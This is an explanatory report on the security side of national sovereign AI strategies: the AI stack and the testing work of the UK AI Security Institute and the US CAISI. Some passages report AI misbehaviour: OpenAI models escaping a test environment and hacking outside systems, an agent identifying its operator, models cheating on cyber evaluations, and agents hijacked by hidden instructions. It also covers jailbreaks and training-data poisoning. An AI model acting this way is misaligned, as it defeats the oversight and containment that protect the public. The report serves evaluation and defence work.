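# National security functions within sovereign AI strategies

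## What sovereign AI means and where security enters it

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to develop, run and govern artificial intelligence on its own terms, in whole or for chosen parts of the technology. Governments want it for reasons including economic growth, public services in the national language, and a say in international rules. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, compared national strategies and found that national security is also a pressing reason for most of them. Besides spending on computers and models, some governments have built up an AI security function, meaning the public bodies and powers used to find, test for and respond to AI risks to national security and public safety. What this function can do depends on which parts of AI the state controls and what the government means by security.

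The phrase "sovereign AI" is recent, and the chip company Nvidia did much to spread it. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that every country needs to build its own sovereign AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) describes Nvidia as a main promoter and beneficiary of the idea, with sovereign AI reportedly bringing in about 14% of its revenue.

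Writers disagree about how much a state must own before its AI counts as sovereign. A strict definition on Lawfare, a US site covering law and national security, requires government policy to put domestic actors in charge of the models, infrastructure and data, which hardly any country could satisfy. Meinhardt and colleagues ask only that a state can make deliberate, independent decisions about AI, whatever mixture of foreign and domestic parts it uses. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the wide middle of that spectrum "partial sovereignty". The looser definitions fit what states actually do, but they also allow vendors to call nearly anything sovereign.

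*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (University of Cambridge, 2025) distinguishes sovereignty over AI infrastructure from the sovereignty a state exercises through its governance and security work. Sovereignty over infrastructure depends on who owns the chips and buildings and who can switch them off. The other kind depends on whether a state has the judgement and authority to examine an AI system, set terms for its use and step in when it fails. A country can have one without the other. It might host a large cluster of chips but employ nobody able to assess the models running on them, or it might run an excellent testing laboratory but rent all its computing from abroad.

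### The AI stack, layer by layer

AI depends on a series of layers called the stack. The Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* (2026) adopts Huang's "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Tanner and colleagues count data separately and add several more layers, including minerals, networks and skilled people. Six layers are enough to show where control lies and how soon an interruption causes harm, which ranges from minutes at one layer to years at another.

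Most states can control energy more easily than the other layers because they license the power stations and the grid, but it is still a bottleneck. Tanner and colleagues report that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, while permits for new plants and high-voltage lines in the United States and the European Union can take a decade or more. A state that runs short of power has to leave expensive chips idle. Most states have less control over the minerals beneath this layer. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces 98% of its primary gallium, and when Washington tightened chip controls in 2023, Beijing restricted gallium and germanium exports to the United States.

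The chip layer has the fewest suppliers. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing capacity in use at over 66% in late 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the specialised memory inside them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits. The US government also restricts who can buy the chips through export controls, which are legal limits on passing a technology to foreign countries or persons. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, these controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

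A state that loses its chip supply keeps the chips it has, so the damage builds slowly. Epoch AI found that leading chip designs are used to train the most advanced models for a median of 3.9 years after release. China is the current example of a state in this position. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of China's total AI computing power by the end of 2025, though the range around this estimate is wide.

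Data centres turn chips into compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share held by five American companies at 71% at the end of 2025. A state that rents from a foreign cloud provider could lose access immediately, because the service can be cut off remotely and without warning. The University of Cambridge contrasts this with physical manufacturing. "Sovereign" cloud products reduce the risk only in part. Microsoft lets customers hold their own encryption keys so that it cannot read their data, but this does not guarantee that the service will keep running. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, which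 Meinhardt and colleagues interpret as an admission that the companies remain subject to US law.

A government that moves from an American cloud to its own data centre usually still relies on American chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, shows that 45% of the national infrastructure projects it tracks use Nvidia processors.

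Data differs from the other layers because no single supplier could cut it off. The United States and China have an advantage in general training data because of their huge user bases and fairly permissive rules, but most states hold health records, legal texts and writing in their own languages that nobody else has in the same depth. A lack of usable data leaves a state dependent on models that handle its language and law poorly, but the more immediate worry is that someone else will read the data it holds.

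What a state loses when a supplier cuts off access to a model depends on how the state gets the model. American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. If a ministry uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can change or withdraw it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A state that holds a copy can keep running it after the supplier has gone, but won't get newer versions. Many governments use open-weight models. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS data that disclose what they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. Singapore, however, moved its SEA-LION model from Llama to Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

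Applications are the products people use directly, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's fraud detector. Far more firms compete at this layer, and a country can build good applications without a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. But Tanner and colleagues warn that an application may be a thin wrapper over someone else's model. When lower layers of the stack fail, the public experiences the failure through applications, as a cancelled scan or a frozen payment.

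No country controls all of this, so a sovereign AI strategy is in practice a decision about which dependencies to accept. Tanner and colleagues call full independence "structurally infeasible for almost any country", and CNAS includes the United States in that judgement because it too relies on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment.

### What governments are building

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index*, first published in April 2026, gives a fair picture of what governments have chosen. To be included, a project must have material government support, meaning both a documented commitment and an actual contribution such as money, land or computing time. It must treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, whether for national security, the economy, or language and culture. It must also put a non-trivial sum into infrastructure, models or data. Where budgets are public, that means at least $2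 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models or data. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as projects that began before December 2022, unless an older facility has since received new AI investment.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026) counted 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026. Of these new projects, 80% were for infrastructure, up from 62% in the previous six months, and 5% were for data. Two in five of the countries had only one project. Very few had working programmes in all three of compute, models and data; CNAS names India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan.

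These figures count projects, so they are a poor measure of scale. A $3.5 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi and a $4.2 million computing grant at the University of Cape Town each count once, and some entries are announced projects that may never happen. The counting rules matter even more for security, because CNAS excludes regulatory and governance frameworks that come without technology investment. A laboratory that only tests other people's models would not qualify. In Cambridge's terms, the index tracks sovereignty over infrastructure. A government could double its security staff without adding to the count, so the 80% figure isn't evidence that governments neglect oversight, though it does show where the money for building is going.

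### Three meanings of national security

Governments defend much of this spending as a matter of national security, and the phrase covers at least three different jobs.

One security function is protecting the public from dangerous AI. A capable model could help a terrorist group or hostile state do something it otherwise couldn't, or cause serious harm that nobody intended. The risk is much the same wherever the model was built. Tanner and colleagues list fears of this kind among the reasons states build up capacity to counter malicious uses. This function can extend well beyond public safety. Chatham House describes China's approach as driven by both public safety and regime stability, and a government with both aims may end up protecting itself from the public.

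Protecting the nation's own AI is a different task. It means preventing the theft of model weights or sensitive data, and guarding against a supplier or its government stopping delivery. These threats may well come from an ally. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House reports growing concern about this even in countries friendly to the United States. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* dates Europe's urgency to 2025, when US foreign and trade policy changed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that "we do not have a reliable U.S. partner any longer".

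The state is also a customer for AI, which it uses in defence and intelligence. The UK's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defence, and Israel invests in military robotics and autonomous warfare. CNAS's newer entries include a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian defence data platform.

The three jobs need different tools, and sometimes they conflict. A national data centre offers some protection against cut-off and gives the armed forces somewhere to process secret material, but it does almost nothing to stop a criminal from misusing a foreign model. The conflict is sharpest with open-weight models, which free a state from its supplier. Defenders of closed models argue, as Tanner and colleagues note, that open release makes it easier for malicious actors to remove safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop a model from giving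 dangerous help. A minister who funds an open national model for security may therefore reduce the risk of cut-off but increase the danger to the public.

### Safety, security and who does the work

AI safety and AI security overlap, and officials often use the words interchangeably. Safety usually concerns unintended harm caused by an AI system, as when an automated agent misreads an instruction and deletes a hospital's records. Security usually concerns deliberate harm by people who misuse, attack or steal a system. The distinction is less clear for more capable systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into outside systems, the first publicly known incident of its kind according to CNAS. This security breach had no human attacker and was caused by a safety failure.

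Even so, in February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). That June, the US renamed its equivalent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test AI models for their governments, and neither is a regulator.

Three kinds of public body work on AI, and people easily mix them up. A security body tests models, studies threats and advises ministers. A regulator enforces rules, using powers granted by legislation to demand information, impose fines or block a product. An industrial-policy unit spends money and makes deals to build up domestic companies and capacity. Their incentives also differ. An industrial-policy unit trying to attract a foreign AI company has reasons to go easy on it that a regulator should not share.

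In Britain, separate bodies handle AI security and investment. AISI evaluates frontier models, while the Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to back national champions and aims to make the UK the partner of choice for frontier AI companies. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can also block company takeovers or attach conditions to them on security grounds. The University of Cambridge found in November 2025 that nobody had a clear process for identifying where deployed systems depended on foreign-controlled AI in ways that left the country vulnerable. Neither AISI nor the Sovereign AI Unit was clearly responsible for the risk of being cut off from that AI.

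### Five views of the security function

People who agree that a state needs a security function still disagree about how it should work. Some want governments to test models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them, which lack legal force but give governments early access and technical cooperation. Others want legislation, because a company can walk away from an agreement. Those who favor more intervention would let the state control who may obtain or use the most capable models. Advocates of domestic ownership believe a state is secure only if it owns its technology and can keep it running if a foreign supplier withdraws. Advocates of relying on allies reply that almost no state can afford this, and that friendly countries should share testing, compute and models.

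Governments often combine these views. The United States tests models by agreement and restricts chip exports by law. The UK tests American companies' models while funding British competitors, and it signed a technology deal with the United States in September 2025.

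## What a national AI security body does

The day-to-day work of national AI security includes testing domestic and foreign models, guarding the machines they run on, vetting the buyers of AI companies, handling incidents and advising other parts of government. Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI do most of the testing in their countries, while older agencies deal with spies, takeovers and cyberattacks.

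CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but it published most of its work under the earlier name. Its mandate covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

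### Measuring dangerous capabilities

To design a capability test, staff start from a harm, such as a break-in to a company's network, and work back to the skills an attacker would need. They turn each skill into tasks with checkable answers, run a model on them repeatedly and compare its results with those of human specialists. Ministers then learn roughly what sort of person the model could stand in for. The test examines the model layer of the stack, but it mostly protects people further up, who use the hospitals, banks and networks that a capable model could help someone attack.

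AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70, graded by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with up to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

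To track progress, the institute converts its narrow-task results into a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Every model gets the same budget per task of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

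In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 5.9 hours in a year. Leaving any single model out of the estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and even at 5.0 months the horizon would grow about 5.3 times in a year. A ministry that reviews AI cyber risk once a year would therefore end each cycle with a figure that is too low by a factor of five or more. If it reviewed every quarter, the horizon would still grow by more than half between reviews.

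The institute's own estimates became outdated just as fast. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies growth of only 2.8 times a year. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above even the faster trend. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or longer, so the suite is now too easy to measure the model's limit. A later version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

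Other groups have found similar rates with different tests. UK AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software results of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months since 2024, based on tests with ten security professionals. Newer models have kept improving. In tests that the security firm Irregular ran with OpenAI, described in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The trend is not guaranteed to continue, but these measurements give governments no basis for planning for a slowdown.

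Biology and chemistry are harder to test, because no responsible laboratory would make a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work. UK AISI starts by asking models difficult questions, on which it reports that people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the best models far ahead of these experts in biology and close behind them in chemistry. A high score shows that a model knows a lot, but not that it can guide a beginner through an experiment, so the institute also asks models to write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

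Officials most want to know the uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires human participants as well as models, and the methods are still unsettled. NIST has a draft guide to uplift studies open for public comment until February 2027. In October 2026, UK AISI published a related test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will be less effective than officials might hope.

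### What the scores leave out

The cyber ranges have no defenders watching the network, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. A high score therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly protected network once inside. Nobody can infer from the score how the model would perform against a well-run bank, and UK AISI does not claim to know.

Low scores are just as easy to misread. According to The Decoder's report on an AISI study, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a smaller budget would have concluded that the models lacked the skill. UK AISI warns that tests with fixed budgets can systematically understate capability. The 2.5-million-token cap makes old and new models comparable, but measuring what a well-funded attacker could do requires a different test.

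In July 2026 UK AISI disclosed that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an unintended shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it doesn't have, and staff have to read long records of its actions to notice. Capability tests also reveal little about what a model will do unprompted, as the 2026 incidents with AI agents showed.

### Testing safeguards

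Both institutes also test safeguards, because a dangerous skill matters less if the model won't use it for a criminal. Acting as hostile users, testers send plainly harmful requests and count the refusals, then try again with jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks meant to get around the model's training. CAISI also grades how much relevant detail each answer contains, because a jailbroken model may still produce nothing useful. The developer can retrain a model that refuses too little, and can fix weak filters around the model without changing the model itself. This testing protects the model layer and every application that relies on it.

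Much of this work happens in private between the institute and the company, and UK AISI has described continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some results become public, such as the institute's February 2026 announcement of an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Good safeguards still make an attack take more time and skill, and they give the developer a chance to notice it. But a minister who hears that a model "has safeguards" should ask how long they held up and against which attackers.

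Open-weight models have far fewer safeguards to test, because a developer can't monitor, filter or ban users who run the model on their own machines, and those users can often train the refusals away. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. UK AISI tried this on open-weight protein models and found in October 2026 that it worked well and did little damage to other abilities, but that someone determined might be able to reverse it with further training.

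### Assessing foreign models

A security body also wants to know how advanced a rival country's models are and whether they are safe for domestic firms to use. CAISI usually waits for a Chinese developer to publish its model's weights, then downloads them and runs the model on cloud servers it controls. This doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but the results may differ from what customers get through the developer's own service, especially on safeguards.

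CAISI published its first such evaluation in September 2025, on instructions from President Trump's AI Action Plan. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model solved over 20% more of the cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

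Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to be hijacked, which happens when an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing messages and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

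The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented these findings as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to read the evaluation with some care. An agency ordered to assess adversaries' products has an incentive to find fault with them. The hijacking result would matter to a buyer regardless of the politics, because it concerns harm to the user. The jailbreak comparison matters less for open models, because their refusals are easy to remove.

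The test language also affected the results. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A security body that tested only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it combined nine benchmarks into one score by adapting item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits these values to all the results and puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5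 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek had reported results level with those of models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three public mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private result deserves more trust because developers can tune a model to public tests, and some of the questions may have leaked into the model's training data. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek did better on price this time, costing less than the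 closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

In its next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model, from another Beijing company, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June. Its overall ability matched that of an American model from December 2025, and its cyber ability matched that of one from February 2026. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI led with these findings, which suggests that it does not write only to please Washington.

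GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI sent it. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, without mentioning harm. On the full exploit benchmark, which uses 41 real flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, it earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models.

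By July the two governments were testing models together and faster. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Because the assessment was done quickly, Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark and had a wide margin of error.

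UK AISI's separate work provides a check on the American figures. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them on cyber tasks, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The check isn't wholly independent, because the two institutes share some software and test designs, but Britain had less to gain from the result. The gap is also the time defenders have to fix their systems before similar attack skills become available to anyone with enough computers. A security body that takes half a year to publish may therefore warn them too late.

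Some developers now delay their releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in August because of its hacking ability, and used the time to strengthen safety controls. Smaller institutes do this kind of assessment too, and a country doesn't need its own frontier developer to test a model it can download. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled from the previous model.

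### Protecting weights, chips and data centres

Theft of a closed model is so serious because the weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief gets the result of an enormous training run and can remove the safeguards at leisure. Recovering the file would be of little use to the developer, since the thief may have made other copies.

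Most of the protection is ordinary security work done to an unusually high standard. A company keeps the model weights on isolated machines, restricts which staff can reach them, encrypts stored copies and limits how much data can leave the network at once. It also has to consider insiders, who may already have the access an outside hacker would spend months trying to gain. Data centres need physical guards and reliable power and cooling, because a saboteur can stop a cluster of chips by cutting off either supply.

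Intelligence and cyber agencies lead this work because they know how hostile states operate. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on computer security, and the National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises on buildings and staff. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives operators closer contact with these agencies and more help in an emergency. In April 2024, the AI Security Center at the US National Security Agency published guidance on running AI systems securely, together with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber agencies of allied countries, including Britain. The guidance includes isolating model weights, but private companies don't have to follow it.

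The testing institutes contribute knowledge of how models themselves create security weaknesses. UK AISI has built a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the sealed environments meant to contain them. It also placed an agent in such an environment on its own research platform, and the agent worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity. Another UK AISI study, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, suggested that attackers could corrupt a model by planting material in its training data more easily than researchers had believed.

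An institute that handles dangerous models is a target and a possible source of accidents. AISI announced changes to its testing environment in October 2026, after one of that year's agent incidents began in its own tests, and acknowledged that work remained. Any state that sets up a testing body will need to pay for this kind of security before the first evaluation, so the body will cost more than a small team of researchers with rented computers.

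### Screening foreign investment

A foreign state that can't steal a technology may be able to buy the company that makes it. Investment screening lets a government examine such deals, and it can protect any layer of the stack where a company is for sale. Britain does this under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came fully into force in January 2022.

The Act's compulsory part applies to sensitive areas of the economy. Regulations made in 2021 listed 17, including AI, computing hardware, data infrastructure and energy. A buyer who wants more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company doing specified work in one of these areas must first notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval has no legal effect. As drafted in 2021, the AI category covered only companies developing AI to identify or track people, objects or events, or for advanced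 robotics or cyber security.

Officials in the Investment Security Unit, which has been in the Cabinet Office since 2023, normally have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a full assessment. That assessment lasts another 30 working days, and ministers can extend it by 45. They can attach conditions to a deal, such as limits on the buyer's access to sensitive information. Ministers can also call in deals that did not have to be notified, including small stakes that give the buyer real influence and purchases of assets such as patents or software. If the parties never told the government about a deal, it can generally call the deal in up to five years later. These powers apply to buyers of any nationality, including British buyers.

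The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was a technology licence. In July 2022 the business secretary stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company because the technology had possible military uses. Ministers could not have blocked the deal under a law that covered only company shares.

Screening deals with a change of control, but a country can become dependent on a foreign supplier without one. A ministry that signs a contract for an American model, or a hospital that moves its records to a foreign cloud, makes no acquisition that the Act covers. Screening therefore does almost nothing to address the University of Cambridge's concern about unmapped dependence. The American system has a similar limit, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews only purchases and certain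 investments, which the president can block.

### Incident reporting and response

When prevention fails, someone must learn of the incident quickly and know whom to contact. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated public body of a particular event. The difference matters to a company's lawyers because a firm may be willing to discuss general lessons with competitors but reluctant to put its own failure on an official record.

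Response means limiting the damage. For a runaway agent, that might involve cutting its network access, cancelling its passwords and saving the logs before anyone restarts the machine. Some of this is familiar to any cyber team, but with AI, engineers may not know why the model acted as it did, so they can't be sure that a fix will hold. If the model came from an outside company, perhaps only that company can change or withdraw it, and if the weights are open, even the original developer can't change or withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

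*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes how the American government divides responsibility for AI incidents. The AI Action Plan calls for existing emergency procedures to cover AI failures, to limit the harm to essential services when a system fails. NIST, including CAISI, leads work with the AI and cyber security industries on standards and response frameworks, and has since published recommended practices for incidents during model training and testing. CISA and the FBI remain responsible for responding to and investigating serious cyberattacks. Britain divides the work similarly, with the NCSC managing major cyber incidents and AISI providing technical analysis of model behaviour. A good response mainly protects the data centre and application layers, where an outage or break-in first does harm.

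### Advice to ministers, buyers and standards bodies

Most of a testing institute's findings are useful only if others act on them. AISI measures the trend in cyber capability so that the government can prepare, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice for businesses, such as how to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. AISI has also moved towards recommending practices directly to developers. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier companies most urgently need.

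Procurement gives companies some commercial reason to follow this advice, because those that want government customers need to satisfy the testers. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of models for USAi, a shared AI service for federal agencies. This evaluation protects the application layer where the state is the user. A small country could use results published by larger institutes when buying AI for its own government, but it would still need someone who can judge whether a test run in English on an American cloud applies to its hospitals or courts.

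Standards work is slower and receives less attention. NIST publishes guidance on topics such as the statistics of model testing. The two institutes also compare methods with partners through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. If countries agree on how to run a test, a developer can take it once and several governments can use the result.

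The two institutes don't serve identical interests, however. CAISI is also mandated to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international standards. A foreign ministry can still use CAISI's measurements, but should expect its policy advice to favour American companies. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. That would bring technical advice closer to the people making decisions, but would also make it harder for outsiders to separate the centre's measurements from politics.

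### Who does which task

Testing and advice need compute as well as staff. The UK Compute Roadmap of July 2025 guarantees compute to both AISI, which does security testing, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in companies. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) describes this arrangement at Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,400 Nvidia superchips. AISI has used it for research, including on corrupted training data, and companies with Sovereign AI funding are also building on British public computing. The guarantee helps most with research and open-weight models, because AISI still needs the developer's permission to test a closed model, however many chips it has.

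The table shows who is mainly responsible for each task. Agencies often share the work. In the United States, for example, CAISI leads only the unclassified tests and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on other tests.

| Task | United Kingdom | United States | Layers it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | AISI | CAISI, with defence, energy and intelligence agencies | Models |
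| Safeguard tests | AISI | CAISI | Models, applications |
| Assessment of foreign models | AISI | CAISI, with intelligence agencies | Models, applications |
| Protection against theft and sabotage | NCSC and National Protective Security Authority | National Security Agency, CISA and FBI | Chips, data centres, data, models |
| Control of chip exports | Department for Business and Trade | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | Chips |
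| Investment screening | Investment Security Unit, Cabinet Office | Committee on Foreign Investment, under the Treasury | Any layer with a company or asset for sale |
| Incident response | NCSC, with technical analysis from AISI | CISA and FBI, with practices from NIST and CAISI | Data centres, applications |
| Advice on procurement and standards | AISI and NCSC | CAISI and the rest of NIST | Models, applications |

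## The case for testing by agreement, without regulatory powers

AISI and CAISI can test a model before its release (pre-deployment testing) only if the developer agrees, and they can't fine anyone or delay a launch if the results are bad. Critics think legislation should give them these powers. People who favour testing by agreement think the testing is good because the institutes lack such powers, and both governments have kept to that position through several changes of name, department and leadership.

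### Why a tester might do better without powers

The main argument is that companies will trust a tester more if it isn't also their regulator. Useful tests require more than ordinary access to a model. Testers may want a version with its safeguards switched off, an explanation of how the filters work, and time with the engineers who built them. A company dealing with a regulator has to assume that anything it hands over could later support a fine, so its lawyers will want to share as little as possible. If the tester can't punish anyone, an engineer can admit that a filter is weak and get help fixing it. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, argued that CAISI's staff had become "a trusted resource" for American AI companies by working in partnership with them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

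American pilots send confidential reports of their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, because they would hesitate to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. This precedent is a good reason to keep the tester separate from the regulator. It gives little support for having no regulator, since aviation still has one and pilots report partly because doing so can spare them a penalty.

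A government can also hire scientists faster than it can pass a law. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task the best AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than thirtyfold in the two years a legislature might spend on a bill, and any test named in the bill would be far too easy by the time it became law. The law could instead leave the choice of tests to a regulator, but the regulator would still need people who know how to test models, and the voluntary institutes already employ them.

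Supporters also expect a light regime to attract investment. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told an awards ceremony in May 2025 that companies want somewhere to have a model checked and that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, companies have commercial reasons to submit to testing because customers are wary of unchecked products, and a permit system would add delay for little gain.

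The investment argument has the least evidence behind it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes "economic investment in AI" to the removal of bureaucratic constraints. But it contains no figures, and American AI investment was already rising steeply before the constraints were removed.

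### Britain's institute moves to the centre of government

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created earlier that year, and it had no powers granted by legislation.

In February 2025 DSIT changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) reports that, according to the department, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. The team's tasks include finding ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images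 of children.

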